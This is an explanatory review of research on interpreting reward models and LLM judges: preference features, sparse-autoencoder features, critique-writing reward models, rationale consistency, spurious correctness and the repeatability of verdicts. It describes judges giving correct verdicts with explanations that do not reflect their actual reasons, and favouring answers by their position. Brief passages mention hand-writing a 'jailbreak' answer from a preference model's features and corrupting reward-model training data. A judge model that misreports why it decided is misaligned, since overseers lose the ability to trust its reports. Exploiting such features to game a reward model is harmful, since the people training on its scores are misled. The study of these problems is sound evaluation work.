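Movva and colleagues tested whether one feature of the preference data affected a reward model trained on it. In the LMArena dataset, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores hardly changed. They had therefore used the feature to find examples that affected how the reward model treated refusals.

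### A principle that reproduces 80 verdicts in 100

Suppose a developer collects 100 of a reward model's verdicts and finds that "prefers concise answers" reproduces 80 of them. This is unlikely to be luck. Even the best of 400 principles that guessed at random would match only about 65. But a different principle, "prefers accurate answers", might do equally well:

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Verdicts matching "concise" | Verdicts matching "accurate" |
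|---|---|---|---|
| The shorter answer is more accurate | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| The longer answer is more accurate | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| All pairs | 100 | 80 | 80 |

In 80 of the pairs, both principles lead to the same answer, so these pairs cannot show which principle the model follows. In the other 20, the model's choices match each principle 10 times. The model may be weighing both qualities, or following a third, such as a confident tone, that tends to accompany them.

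The fit can also fall without any change in the model. Suppose new data contain 20 pairs of the first type and 80 of the second, and the model treats each type as before. "Prefers concise answers" would then match, on average, 17.5 verdicts of the first type and 40 of the second, or about 58 in 100. A developer who relied on the principle to predict the model's behaviour on long technical answers would do little better than guessing.

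To distinguish the principles, the developer could shorten answers without changing their accuracy, introduce errors without changing their length, and see which edits lower the score. These are the same contrastive rewrites as before, so they also need control edits. The developer should also check whether the principle predicts the size of the score differences, because two principles can reproduce the same verdicts but imply different things about which answers the model rewards most.

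Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well, and that their work does not show that the annotators used any of them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume she likes small classes, but a standard reward model could equally learn that she likes names early in the alphabet.

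Their remedy is to have a language model propose 10 to 15 named dimensions and to restrict learning to those. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, this improved predictions of held-out choices. Predictions improved further when participants corrected the preferences the method had inferred for them. For chatbot answers, however, the named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Some of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to people's choices, but there is enough of it that rival principles could also explain those choices.

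An accurate description of the preferences in a dataset can also mislead readers about the reasons for them. In one dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Most of the annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggested that they disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model that learned to penalise sustainability would fit this data well but mark down good answers to questions about the environment.

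### Deriving and verifying rules for a judge

In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) derive general rules to explain judges that output only a label ("harmful" or "harmless"). Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains individual verdicts. For example, one judge labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. A separate language model proposed concepts in favour of each label. A tool called LIME then estimated which words had influenced the judge, and a verifier model discarded any concept that those words did not support. The resulting explanation was "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry".

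The paper's second algorithm, GloVE, merges similar concepts from many such explanations into broader ones. At each merge, it checks that the narrower concepts imply the broader label. The paper describes the concepts as causally sufficient to flip the verdict, but the algorithm never tests this by editing a concept and running the judge again, and its only link to the judge's behaviour is LIME's list of words.

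The researchers measured fidelity, the share of verdicts that the rules reproduce, on seven datasets. It ranged from 71% to 98% for the judge Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for Llama Guard. The highest figures should be compared with what a trivial rule would achieve. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so a single rule that labels everything harmful would match a competent judge almost every time. XSTest is more demanding because it includes safe prompts that sound dangerous. Fidelity on it was 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for Llama Guard.

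Gajcin and colleagues also tested the rules on altered text and counted stable accuracy as a strength. But it can be a weakness in rules meant to describe a judge, because the judge's own accuracy may change. When the researchers surrounded prompts from one dataset with unrelated text, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. The rules and the judge had been almost equally accurate on the full dataset. If the same was true of the 100 prompts in this test, the rules must have disagreed with the judge on at least 32% of the altered prompts, compared with 17% originally, and so described it less accurately.

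GloVE's rules did little to help people predict the judge's verdicts. In a study with 18 participants, those who saw GloVE's rules correctly predicted 60% of the verdicts on XSTest, compared with 58% for those who saw rules from an older method. The difference was not statistically significant. Guessing between two labels would give about 50%.

### Naming features inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder can also work on a reward model's internal activations. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built one into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 network, passes the activations at the last token through the autoencoder, and computes the reward as

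$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. GPT-4o then names each feature after reading texts that activate it. Interpretability did not cost accuracy. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1.

The contributions $z_i w_i$ add up to the score, so they account exactly for the last step. The names given to the features are much less exact. GPT-4o described one feature as relating to communication, privacy and ethical considerations, but the texts that activate it include "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another, labelled derogatory and offensive, activates on advice about living frugally and using aliases. An explanation that names only three features could also leave most of the score unexplained, because up to 192 of 65,536 features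 are active for each answer in the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

As a test, Zhang, Shi and colleagues multiplied the weight of a safety-related feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for other answers. This is good evidence that the feature is active mainly on safe answers. But changing a weight in a sum always changes the score wherever the feature is active, so the test doesn't show how much the feature contributed to the original scores.

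To test whether a feature affects a reward model's verdicts, a tester could set it to zero and count how many verdicts change, then repeat this with random features of similar strength. To check the feature's name, the tester could write new answers that fit the name and see whether they activate the feature. In a similar test, described in the forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers used the features that affected a preference model's reward to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. *SAFER* (2025) instead uses features related to safety to corrupt or clean a reward model's training data.

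*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) interprets two features that distinguish its classes well. One responds clearly to mathematical symbols. The other responds to words such as "think" and "formula" but also to common function words, so the paper calls its interpretation suggestive and does not claim that either feature causes reasoning.

### Writing a critique before the score

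Developers can also change the reward model so that it produces text. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write a critique of a single answer. A numerical layer then computes a score from the question, the answer and the critique. The researchers first trained the model to imitate critiques by Llama 3.1 405B. They then replaced those critiques with ones the model wrote itself, and trained the numerical layer on these using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

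Reward models trained to write critiques by imitating a much larger model were more accurate on RewardBench than ordinary reward models, by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. Win rates when picking the best of 16 answers rose less, by 1.84 and 0.89 points. These gains do not establish that the critiques explain the scores, because the training may have improved the network's internal assessment of answers regardless of what it wrote about a particular one.

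There is some evidence that the numerical layer uses the critique. When Ankner and colleagues trained the layer on the larger model's critiques instead of the model's own, the best-of-16 win rates fell by 3.31 and 1.56 points. This mismatch would not affect a layer that ignored critiques. The layer may still be responding to the critiques' style or length instead of the faults they mention, and it also has direct access to the answer.

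The critiques also don't explain why one answer beat the other, because the model critiques each answer separately. Both might mention a minor omission without indicating which one lowered its answer's score more. A tester could remove one criticism from a critique and rescore the same answer, using a critique that is only reworded as a control. If removing the most serious criticism barely changes the score, the numerical layer's score probably depends on something else.

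## Right verdicts given for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a correct verdict with a bad explanation. A user writes, "My presentation went terribly. I froze up in front of everyone." One answer sympathises and adds three bulleted suggestions. The other mentions the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The judge picks the sympathetic answer, but explains that its bulleted list makes it easier to scan. In the paper's reference explanation, that answer is better because of its empathy.

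If a judge says it chose a response for its bulleted lists, and it really does favour lists, its explanation is faithful even if people preferred the response for its empathy. A second judge might favour lists just as strongly but write about empathy, and its explanation would match the human reasons without being faithful.

Agreement is still worth measuring. A judge that prefers lists will reward them when developers train another model on its verdicts, whether or not its explanations mention the preference. It is also likely to choose the wrong answer when the colder one has the bullet points.

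### Counting the reasons people gave

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, measures rationale consistency, the share of people's reasons that the judge also gives. The data come from HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences from expert annotators who also commented on each answer. GPT-5 split the comments on each comparison into specific reasons and discarded vague ones such as "the response is perfectly helpful". The finished set has 1,000 comparisons, divided equally among general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, with three to seven reasons for each comparison.

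The judge lists its own reasons before giving its verdict, and every judge has to list the same number, such as five. A checker then compares the two lists. It scores each human reason from 0 (missing, contradicted or stated only vaguely) to 1 (fully matched). Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad complaint can't earn several points. For one comparison, the formula is

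$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{(h,a)\in\pi} s(h,a)$$

where $n$ is the number of human reasons, $s(h,a)$ is the score for matching human reason $h$ with the judge's reason $a$, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing of the two lists. The maximum selects the pairing with the highest total. A judge's overall rationale consistency is its average over all the comparisons.

Suppose people rejected Answer B in the pasta example because it gets the boiling point wrong, gives no advice on cooking time, and explains why the pot is slow to boil instead of why the pasta is slow to cook. A judge writes that B has the boiling point backwards (1 point), that B gives the reader little to act on (0.5), and that A is friendlier (0). The judge's total is 1.5 out of 3, so its rationale consistency for this comparison is 0.5.

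The measure is a form of recall, so false reasons don't lower a judge's score except by taking up places in its list. The formula also leaves out the verdict, so a judge can match every human reason and still pick the wrong answer.

### One advertisement, two explanations

In one of the HelpSteer3 comparisons, a user asked for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". Response A gave four ads with hashtags. Response B gave three shorter slogans under a heading that promised fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. The models' explanations were very different:

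| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, Tips | Missed | Matched |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Matched |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Matched |
| Rationale consistency | 0/4 = 0% | 3/4 = 75% |

o3 noted that at least two of A's ads were 110 to 120 characters long. This is right, since the first and last come to 119 and 120 with their hashtags. o3-mini noted only that B's heading mentioned the limit, and did not comment on the length of any ad. It also praised B's emoji and complained that A didn't separate its ads clearly, although A numbers them.

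The fourth human reason is a fault in B, the winning answer, so a judge that listed only its reasons for preferring B could not have scored above 75%. The reference lists record what people criticised, which only partly overlaps with why they chose an answer. GPT-5 was also instructed to keep only problems and errors when it split the comments, so a reason like "A includes a useful tip" may have been left out unless somebody also phrased it as a fault in B.

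Wang and colleagues conclude from o3-mini's explanation that it relied on surface cues. But o3-mini may have detected the missing product name without including it in its explanation, and o3 may have counted characters after it had already settled on B. Editing the answers could test this. If o3 still picks B after A's ads are shortened and the product's name is added, the faults it cited were not necessary for its verdict. Deleting B's heading would test whether o3-mini's verdict depended on it.

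Wang and colleagues call what o3-mini did "deceptive alignment", which can mislead readers who know the phrase from AI safety research. There it normally means that a model has its own aims and behaves well in training to conceal them. They cite work on that subject by Evan Hubinger and colleagues and by Joe Carlsmith, but they use the phrase for any judge that gives the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Their experiments don't test for hidden aims, and o3-mini's praise of emoji isn't evidence that it has them.

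### Results for 19 models

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models on the HelpSteer3 comparisons. Most had similar accuracy, roughly 76% to 82%, but their rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to about 0.4. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash likewise matched Gemini 3 Pro on accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency.

A score of 0.4 means that the best judges gave about 40% of the reasons on the human lists, not that 60% of the judges' own reasons were wrong. The format also makes a perfect score impossible, because a judge limited to five reasons can match at most five of seven, or 0.71.

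It is also unclear what score a person would get, because each human list combines the comments of several annotators, and one annotator may have made only some of the points. In one comparison, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. The rejected answer speculates that a different minister, Geoffrey Howe, may have called himself "mesmerized". The combined list has three reasons for rejecting it: this speculation has no source, the answer never directly denies the hypnosis, and its discussion of metaphor is irrelevant. Judging by the comments printed in the paper, one of the three annotators mentioned only the lack of sources. That annotator would score 0.33 against the combined list, slightly below GPT-5's average of 0.36 across the whole set.

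One example can't establish a human average, and annotators did not have to list five reasons. But without a human average, we can't tell whether 0.4 is far below human performance or close to it. Mikhailov and colleagues did have a human figure to compare judges with, because they ran their automatic test on the annotators' explanations.

Wang and colleagues checked their measure in two ways. First, they replaced the checker, Qwen3 Plus, with DeepSeek-R1. The two checkers' scores for the judges were almost identical, with an $R^2$ of 0.983 (1 would mean one set of scores perfectly predicts the other). This is good evidence that the results don't depend on which of the two models does the matching, but weaker evidence that the matching is right, because both checkers might make the same mistakes, and errors on individual comparisons can cancel out in an average. Second, the researchers inspected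 93 of GPT-5's lists against the original comments and considered them accurate, but they report no similar human check of the matching.

For the second check, the researchers built another dataset from creative writing, with different annotators. The ranking of nine models on it had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on HelpSteer3. The same four models came top on both, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were first and third on HelpSteer3, swapped places. The measure therefore seems able to separate strong judges from weak ones, but small differences between the strong ones may depend on the material. The researchers had removed every comparison on which the annotators disagreed, which reduced the creative-writing set from 350 comparisons to 207.

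### Spurious correctness

Rationale consistency covers all of a judge's explanations, including those for wrong verdicts. Lai and colleagues look only at correct verdicts and measure the share whose explanation misses the reference reasons. They call this spurious correctness:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat{l}_i = l_i \wedge v_i = 0)}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat{l}_i = l_i)}$$

Here $\hat{l}_i$ is the judge's verdict, $l_i$ is the correct label, and $v_i$ is 1 if a checker passes the explanation and 0 if it doesn't. A related measure is the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the explanation are right:

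$$\text{F-Score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{S-Corr})$$

The F stands for fidelity, but neither formula measures faithfulness. Both compare the judge's explanation with somebody else's.

The checker reads the reference explanation and picks out the decisive factors, such as a factual error or a safety problem. It then looks for those factors in the judge's explanation. If the reference cites an arithmetic error and the judge cites poor tone, the judge's explanation fails. An explanation also fails if it is vague or invents faults.

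On HelpSteer3, two judges with nearly equal accuracy got very different results. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B is a larger model that its developers trained as a judge. For every 1,000 comparisons, the published percentages correspond to:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 741 (74.1%) | 747 (74.7%) |
| Correct verdicts with a failed explanation | 296 (40.0% of 741) | 441 (59.0% of 747) |
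| Verdict and explanation both right | 445 (44.5%) | 306 (30.6%) |

Accuracy alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer Qwen3-14B, but RRM-32B was also the worse of the two when Lai and colleagues used them to train another model. Part of the difference in explanations might come from presentation. The paper doesn't specify whether the checker receives a judge's chain of thought or only its final explanation. If it receives only the explanation, a judge that reasons well but summarises tersely would fail more often.

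Stronger models usually had lower rates of spurious correctness. The table also includes RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, another set of preference labels:

| Judge | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: spurious | HelpSteer3: both right | RewardBench 2: spurious | PPE-Preference: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
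| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 68.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 66.0% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 13.9% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% | 54.0% | 18.9% | 26.2% |

Lai and colleagues conclude that models which reason before answering are less prone to spurious correctness. The results for GPT-5 and Claude fit this conclusion, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a higher rate of spurious correctness with thinking than without it on all three datasets.

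These results look much better than those of Wang and colleagues, although both papers used HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave only 36% of the human reasons, while Lai and colleagues found acceptable explanations for 88% of the correct verdicts from its thinking version. The papers use different versions of the test data, but the main difference is probably what they count. Wang and colleagues require an explanation to include every fault on the list, even minor ones and faults in the winner, while Lai and colleagues require only the decisive factors. o3's explanation of the advertisements lost a quarter of its marks for not mentioning hashtags, but would probably pass Lai and colleagues' test. So a rationale consistency of 0.36 doesn't show how often a judge's reasons are wrong. Spurious correctness comes closer to measuring that, provided that the reference reasons are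 good.

### Gemini 3 Pro as author, grader and judge

Two of Lai and colleagues' three datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, contain labels but no reasons, so the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro each pair with the correct label and had it explain why the preferred answer was better. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined human annotators' comments into one explanation. Gemini 3 Pro was then the checker for all three datasets. It was also one of the judges, and it had the lowest spurious correctness on every dataset.

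When Gemini 3 Pro picks the labelled answer in PPE-Preference, the checker compares its explanation with one it wrote for the same choice. A model is likely to agree with its own reasons, so the 1.6% rate may mainly reflect Gemini's consistency with itself.

The pattern across datasets gives this suspicion some support. On HelpSteer3, where people wrote the reference reasons, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 3.5 times its rate on PPE-Preference. For the thinking versions of GPT-5 and Claude, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ratio was between 1.4 and 1.7. On RewardBench 2, GPT-5's rate fell by about as much as Gemini 3 Pro's, so the same contrast doesn't appear there. The datasets also differ in other ways, which makes this weak evidence. A better test would have a different company's model write and grade the references, then check whether Gemini keeps its lead.

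Lai and colleagues support the grading with a human check. People graded 53 of Qwen3-14B's explanations from HelpSteer3 against the reference reasons, and Gemini's grades agreed with theirs with an F1 score of 0.90. This is somewhat reassuring, but about 60% of Qwen3-14B's explanations pass, so a checker that passed everything would score about 0.75 if F1 treats a pass as the positive result. The check also included none of Gemini's own explanations. Because it used the one dataset with human reasons, it tested whether Gemini grades fairly against a given reference, but not whether the references Gemini wrote from labels alone are good.

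There is reason to doubt the reference explanations for these two datasets, because Gemini wrote all of them to justify verdicts it had been given and was not allowed to dispute. It was told to support the given label and, if the answers had no important differences, to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified it. If a label is wrong or arbitrary, Gemini still has to supply a reason for it, and other judges then lose marks for not giving the same reason.

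Wang and colleagues warn against this kind of substitution. They argue that language models' preferences may not reflect how people judge, and that researchers will need human annotation for the foreseeable future, though they acknowledge it is expensive. Lai and colleagues also say that human reasons would be ideal, but few datasets contain them.

### More than one good reason

People can prefer the same answer for different, equally valid reasons, and a fixed reference list penalises a judge for giving valid reasons that aren't on it. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, a user wants a list of moves for a fictional fighter called Valencia Inferno. The worse answer's faults on the human list are writing "streets of anger" instead of "Streets of Rage", inconsistent formatting and a missing section. One judge noticed the missing section, and also that the answer said "novelists" instead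 of "movelist" and misspelled the fighter's name. The last two errors are real but weren't on the human list, so the judge scored 0.33.

The advertisement example also depends on interpretation. All four of Response A's ads would be under 100 characters without their hashtags, and the user never said the limit was in characters. If the limit meant 100 words, a judge would have no reason to mark the ads down for length.

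Lai and colleagues accept that a strict comparison could penalise valid alternatives, but they think this rarely happens in practice. They point out that strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom fail, which suggests to them that the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. This is a reasonable reply for questions with one glaring error. But strong models may also agree because they learned from similar data, or because they write thorough explanations that mention the reference reason among many others. We also can't tell from the strong models' low failure rates how often RRM-32B failed because it gave a valid reason that the reference left out.

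Research on a simpler task suggests that people's reasons for the same verdict vary quite a lot. In natural language inference, annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of items, annotators chose the same label but gave very different explanations. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted explanations into categories of reasoning and found that annotators who chose the same label often reasoned differently, although those who reasoned in the same way usually chose the same label. If preferences between chatbot answers work similarly, one person's reasons are a poor standard for everyone who agrees with the verdict. Pooling several annotators' reasons helps, but the longer list lowers every judge's recall.

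### Whether people know their own reasons

Human explanations can be unfaithful too. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted an experiment on choice blindness, which is the failure to notice when someone swaps the option you chose for the one you rejected. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses, and the researchers swapped their choice in 200 trials. Some participants did not report the swap and justified the response they had rejected, giving reasons that can't have produced their original choice.

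In the same experiment, some participants who reported no swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered why they made it. The experiment also involved deception, which HelpSteer3's annotators didn't face. It shows that people can invent reasons for a preference, but not how often they do so in ordinary annotation.

Annotators' preferences may not be stable either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often form opinions on the spot, particularly on questions of values. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority's view of whether content was harmful. The reasons annotators write down can't explain a settled preference if they never had one.

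Wang and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that asking annotators for reasons makes them compare the answers more carefully. That would improve the labels even if the stated reasons did not cause the choice. Many of the reasons can also be checked against the answers. A reader can see whether Response A names the product, and if it doesn't, that is a good reason to prefer B even if the annotator noticed it only while writing the comment. The objection is stronger for reasons about taste and tone, where nothing in the text settles whether a reason is good.

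### Checking reasons without a reference

A checker may not need a list of human reasons to tell whether a judge had a good reason. The checker in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, which accepts any substantive reason, would reject the remark about the bulleted list without knowing that people had mentioned empathy. It would also pass a judge that found a real factual error every annotator had missed, whereas rationale consistency would give no credit for finding that error.

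Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) also avoid reference explanations in *Judging the Justification*, arguing that references are costly and don't necessarily establish whether a judge's reasons support its verdict. Their method, DECERT, directly checks whether the reasons are valid and consistent with the verdict. When a judge gives the same correct verdict several times with different explanations, these checks can distinguish the better explanations from the worse ones.

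Without a reference, however, the checker has to judge by itself whether a reason is valid. If the judge claims that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains, a checker that makes the same mistake will accept the explanation. A human-written list that includes the correct boiling point would expose the error.

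## Whether repeated runs and different models give the same reasons

When a checker shares a judge's mistake, their agreement will look like confirmation. The same problem arises whenever people trust a reason because it recurs, whether in repeated runs of one judge or across several judges.

A judge's reasons are repeatable if it gives them again when a tester reruns the comparison, swaps the order of the answers or rewords the prompt. Reasons overlap if two judges both give them for the same comparison. An explanation transfers if it leads a second model to the answer that the first model gave. Testers can measure all three without knowing why any model chose as it did, so the measurements are easy to make, but none of them directly tests whether an explanation is faithful.

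### Repeating the same comparison

Most research on repeatability concerns verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, in random order. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ count the runs that ended in each verdict, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a judge picks Answer A in 43 runs and Answer B in 7. Its flip rate is 14%, close to the average of 13.6% for the two judges. Two runs of this judge would disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), since either run could be the one that gives B. Yagubyan's conclusion that roughly one evaluation in seven would change on a second run is therefore too low.

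The flip rate varied widely between questions. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs for 8 of the 29 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for 10. But each judge had a flip rate above 20% on 8 pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one. That pair must have produced some ties, because the rate can't exceed 50% with only two verdicts. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so verdicts on ordinary comparisons are probably more stable.

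The order of the answers varied between runs, so the flip rate reflects both random sampling and the effect of order. A judge that always picked the first answer would choose each answer in about half the runs and have a flip rate of about 50%, even though the order determined every verdict.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Changing the prompt changed the most common verdict in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions, each with two judges). This is weak evidence about the effect of wording alone, because the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, and 20 runs per case are too few to show which verdict is more common when they are nearly tied.

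Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, separated repetition from order on a much larger scale. They ran 17 judges at temperature zero, three to five times per comparison and in both orders. They used MT-Bench, which has human preferences between chatbot answers, and JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. They measured agreement between repeated runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The results for seven of the judges were:

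| Judge | MT-Bench: agreement between runs | MT-Bench: verdicts changed by swapping | JudgeBench: agreement between runs | JudgeBench: verdicts changed by swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% |
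| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.933 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on both benchmarks, yet swapping the order of the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench. It was also among the three least accurate of the 21 judges in the full study on that benchmark, after correction for chance. This combination of repeatability and bias, which Norman and colleagues call a "consistency–bias paradox", is not contradictory, because a judge can favour the same position on every run. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were stable both across repeated runs and when the answers were swapped.

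Neither study measured whether the reasons stayed the same. Norman and colleagues stored the judges' written reasoning but compared only their verdicts, and Yagubyan compared only verdicts and scores. Norman and colleagues also restricted reasoning in most of the models that have it built in, so their figures may not apply to judges that think at length before deciding.

Unstable verdicts still create a problem for explanations. If a judge picks A in 30 of 50 runs and B in the other 20, a user who runs it once sees one verdict and an argument for it. Chance played a large part in that verdict, and an explanation that mentions only a detail such as the boiling point leaves this out.

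Yagubyan recommends running the judge several times and taking a majority vote. On average, a vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Voting makes the verdict more stable but doesn't produce an explanation for it. If A wins by seven runs to four, the seven explanations for A may give different reasons, and a developer who publishes one of them has chosen it more or less arbitrarily.

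### The same verdict with different reasons

Pawar and colleagues measured whether reasons repeat while choosing a prompt for their tests of necessity and sufficiency. They reran the same query and recorded the share of the three ranked positions where the named factor changed. When models used their own words, the share was 0.929 for choosing a financial advisor and 0.858 for scoring the risk of a request. When models had to choose from a fixed list of factor names, it fell to 0.235 and 0.240.

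Paraphrasing probably explains much of this difference, because "investible assets" in one run and "money available to invest" in the next count as a change. However, a fixed list can also hide real changes, because a model that objects to one passage in the first run and another in the second may have to use the same label both times. The rate at which the meaning changed may therefore lie between the two figures.

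The measure is also sensitive to order. If a model names the same three factors but swaps the top two, two of the three positions have changed and the score is 0.67. Random choice would score 0.94 in the advisor task, which has 18 client details, and 0.67 to 0.75 in the risk task, where each request contains three or four risks. With fixed names, the models were much more repeatable than chance, but they still changed nearly one position in four.

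Pawar and colleagues do not report whether the decisions stayed the same when the reasons changed. Someone testing a judge should compare reasons only between runs that reached the same verdict, and should also check which answer each reason describes. In Zheng and colleagues' business-etiquette example, GPT-4 used almost the same words about each answer in turn. An embedding distance like the one Tapwal and colleagues used could treat those two explanations as nearly identical.

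When a judge's reasons change between runs, the implications depend on whether it wrote them before or after the verdict. Suppose a judge picks Answer A in all ten runs, citing only the boiling point in six and only the cooking tip in four. If it writes the verdict first, it starts from the same input each time and assigns almost the same probabilities to A and B. Whatever made A the likely choice was therefore the same in every run, so at least four of the explanations must be wrong or incomplete.

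If the judge writes its explanation first, each verdict also depends on what that explanation says. A sentence about the boiling point may have led the judge to choose A in six runs, and a sentence about the tip may have led it to the same choice in the other four, so all ten explanations could be faithful. Reasons that change between runs are therefore good evidence against explanations written after the verdict, but ambiguous evidence about those written before it.

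In either case, consistent reasons don't show that an explanation is faithful. A judge can consistently prefer the first answer and just as consistently give the same stock phrase as its reason. Pawar and colleagues chose their fixed list because it gave reproducible answers, and they similarly don't treat reproducibility as evidence that the answers were right.

### When two models name the same factors

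In their main experiment, Pawar and colleagues compared the three factors that different models listed for the same input. The average overlap between pairs of models was 0.676 for choosing an advisor and 0.729 for scoring risk, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper does not give the formula for overlap. Two common measures are the number of shared factors divided by three, and the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared factors by the number of different factors across both lists. If two models share two of their three factors, the first measure gives 0.67 and the Jaccard index gives 0.5.

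These figures mean little without knowing what chance would give. If both models choose 3 of 18 factors at random, each factor on one list has a 3 in 18 chance of appearing on the other. The lists then share half a factor on average, and 0.5 divided by 3 is 0.17. The same kind of calculation gives the other values:

| Random choice | Observed overlap | Chance: share of three | Chance: Jaccard index |
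|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor task, 3 of 18 client details | 0.676 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Risk task, 3 of all 8 categories | 0.729 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Risk task, 3 of the 4 risks present | 0.729 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Risk task, 3 of the 3 risks present | 0.729 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the advisor task, the overlap is far above chance by either measure, but some of it may arise because the models tend to name the same factors whoever the client is. If two models always named financial goals and age, then picked their third factor at random from the other 16, the share of their three factors that matched would average 0.69, slightly above the observed figure. A tester could check for this by comparing one model's factors for a client with another model's factors for a different client. If the overlap hardly falls, the models are naming much the same factors for every client.

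The 28 pairs in the average also include 6 that compare the four GPT-5.4 settings with one another, where the overlap was 0.827. Without those 6, the average for the advisor task falls from 0.676 to about 0.63.

The overlap in the risk task is higher but is weaker evidence, because two models that recognised the three or four risks in a request would have to name mostly the same ones. On the share-of-three measure, models choosing at random from the risks present would overlap more than the real models did, possibly because the real models sometimes named a risk that wasn't there or gave the same passage different labels. The overlap of 0.729 is some evidence that the models usually detected the same risks, but not that they gave them the same weight.

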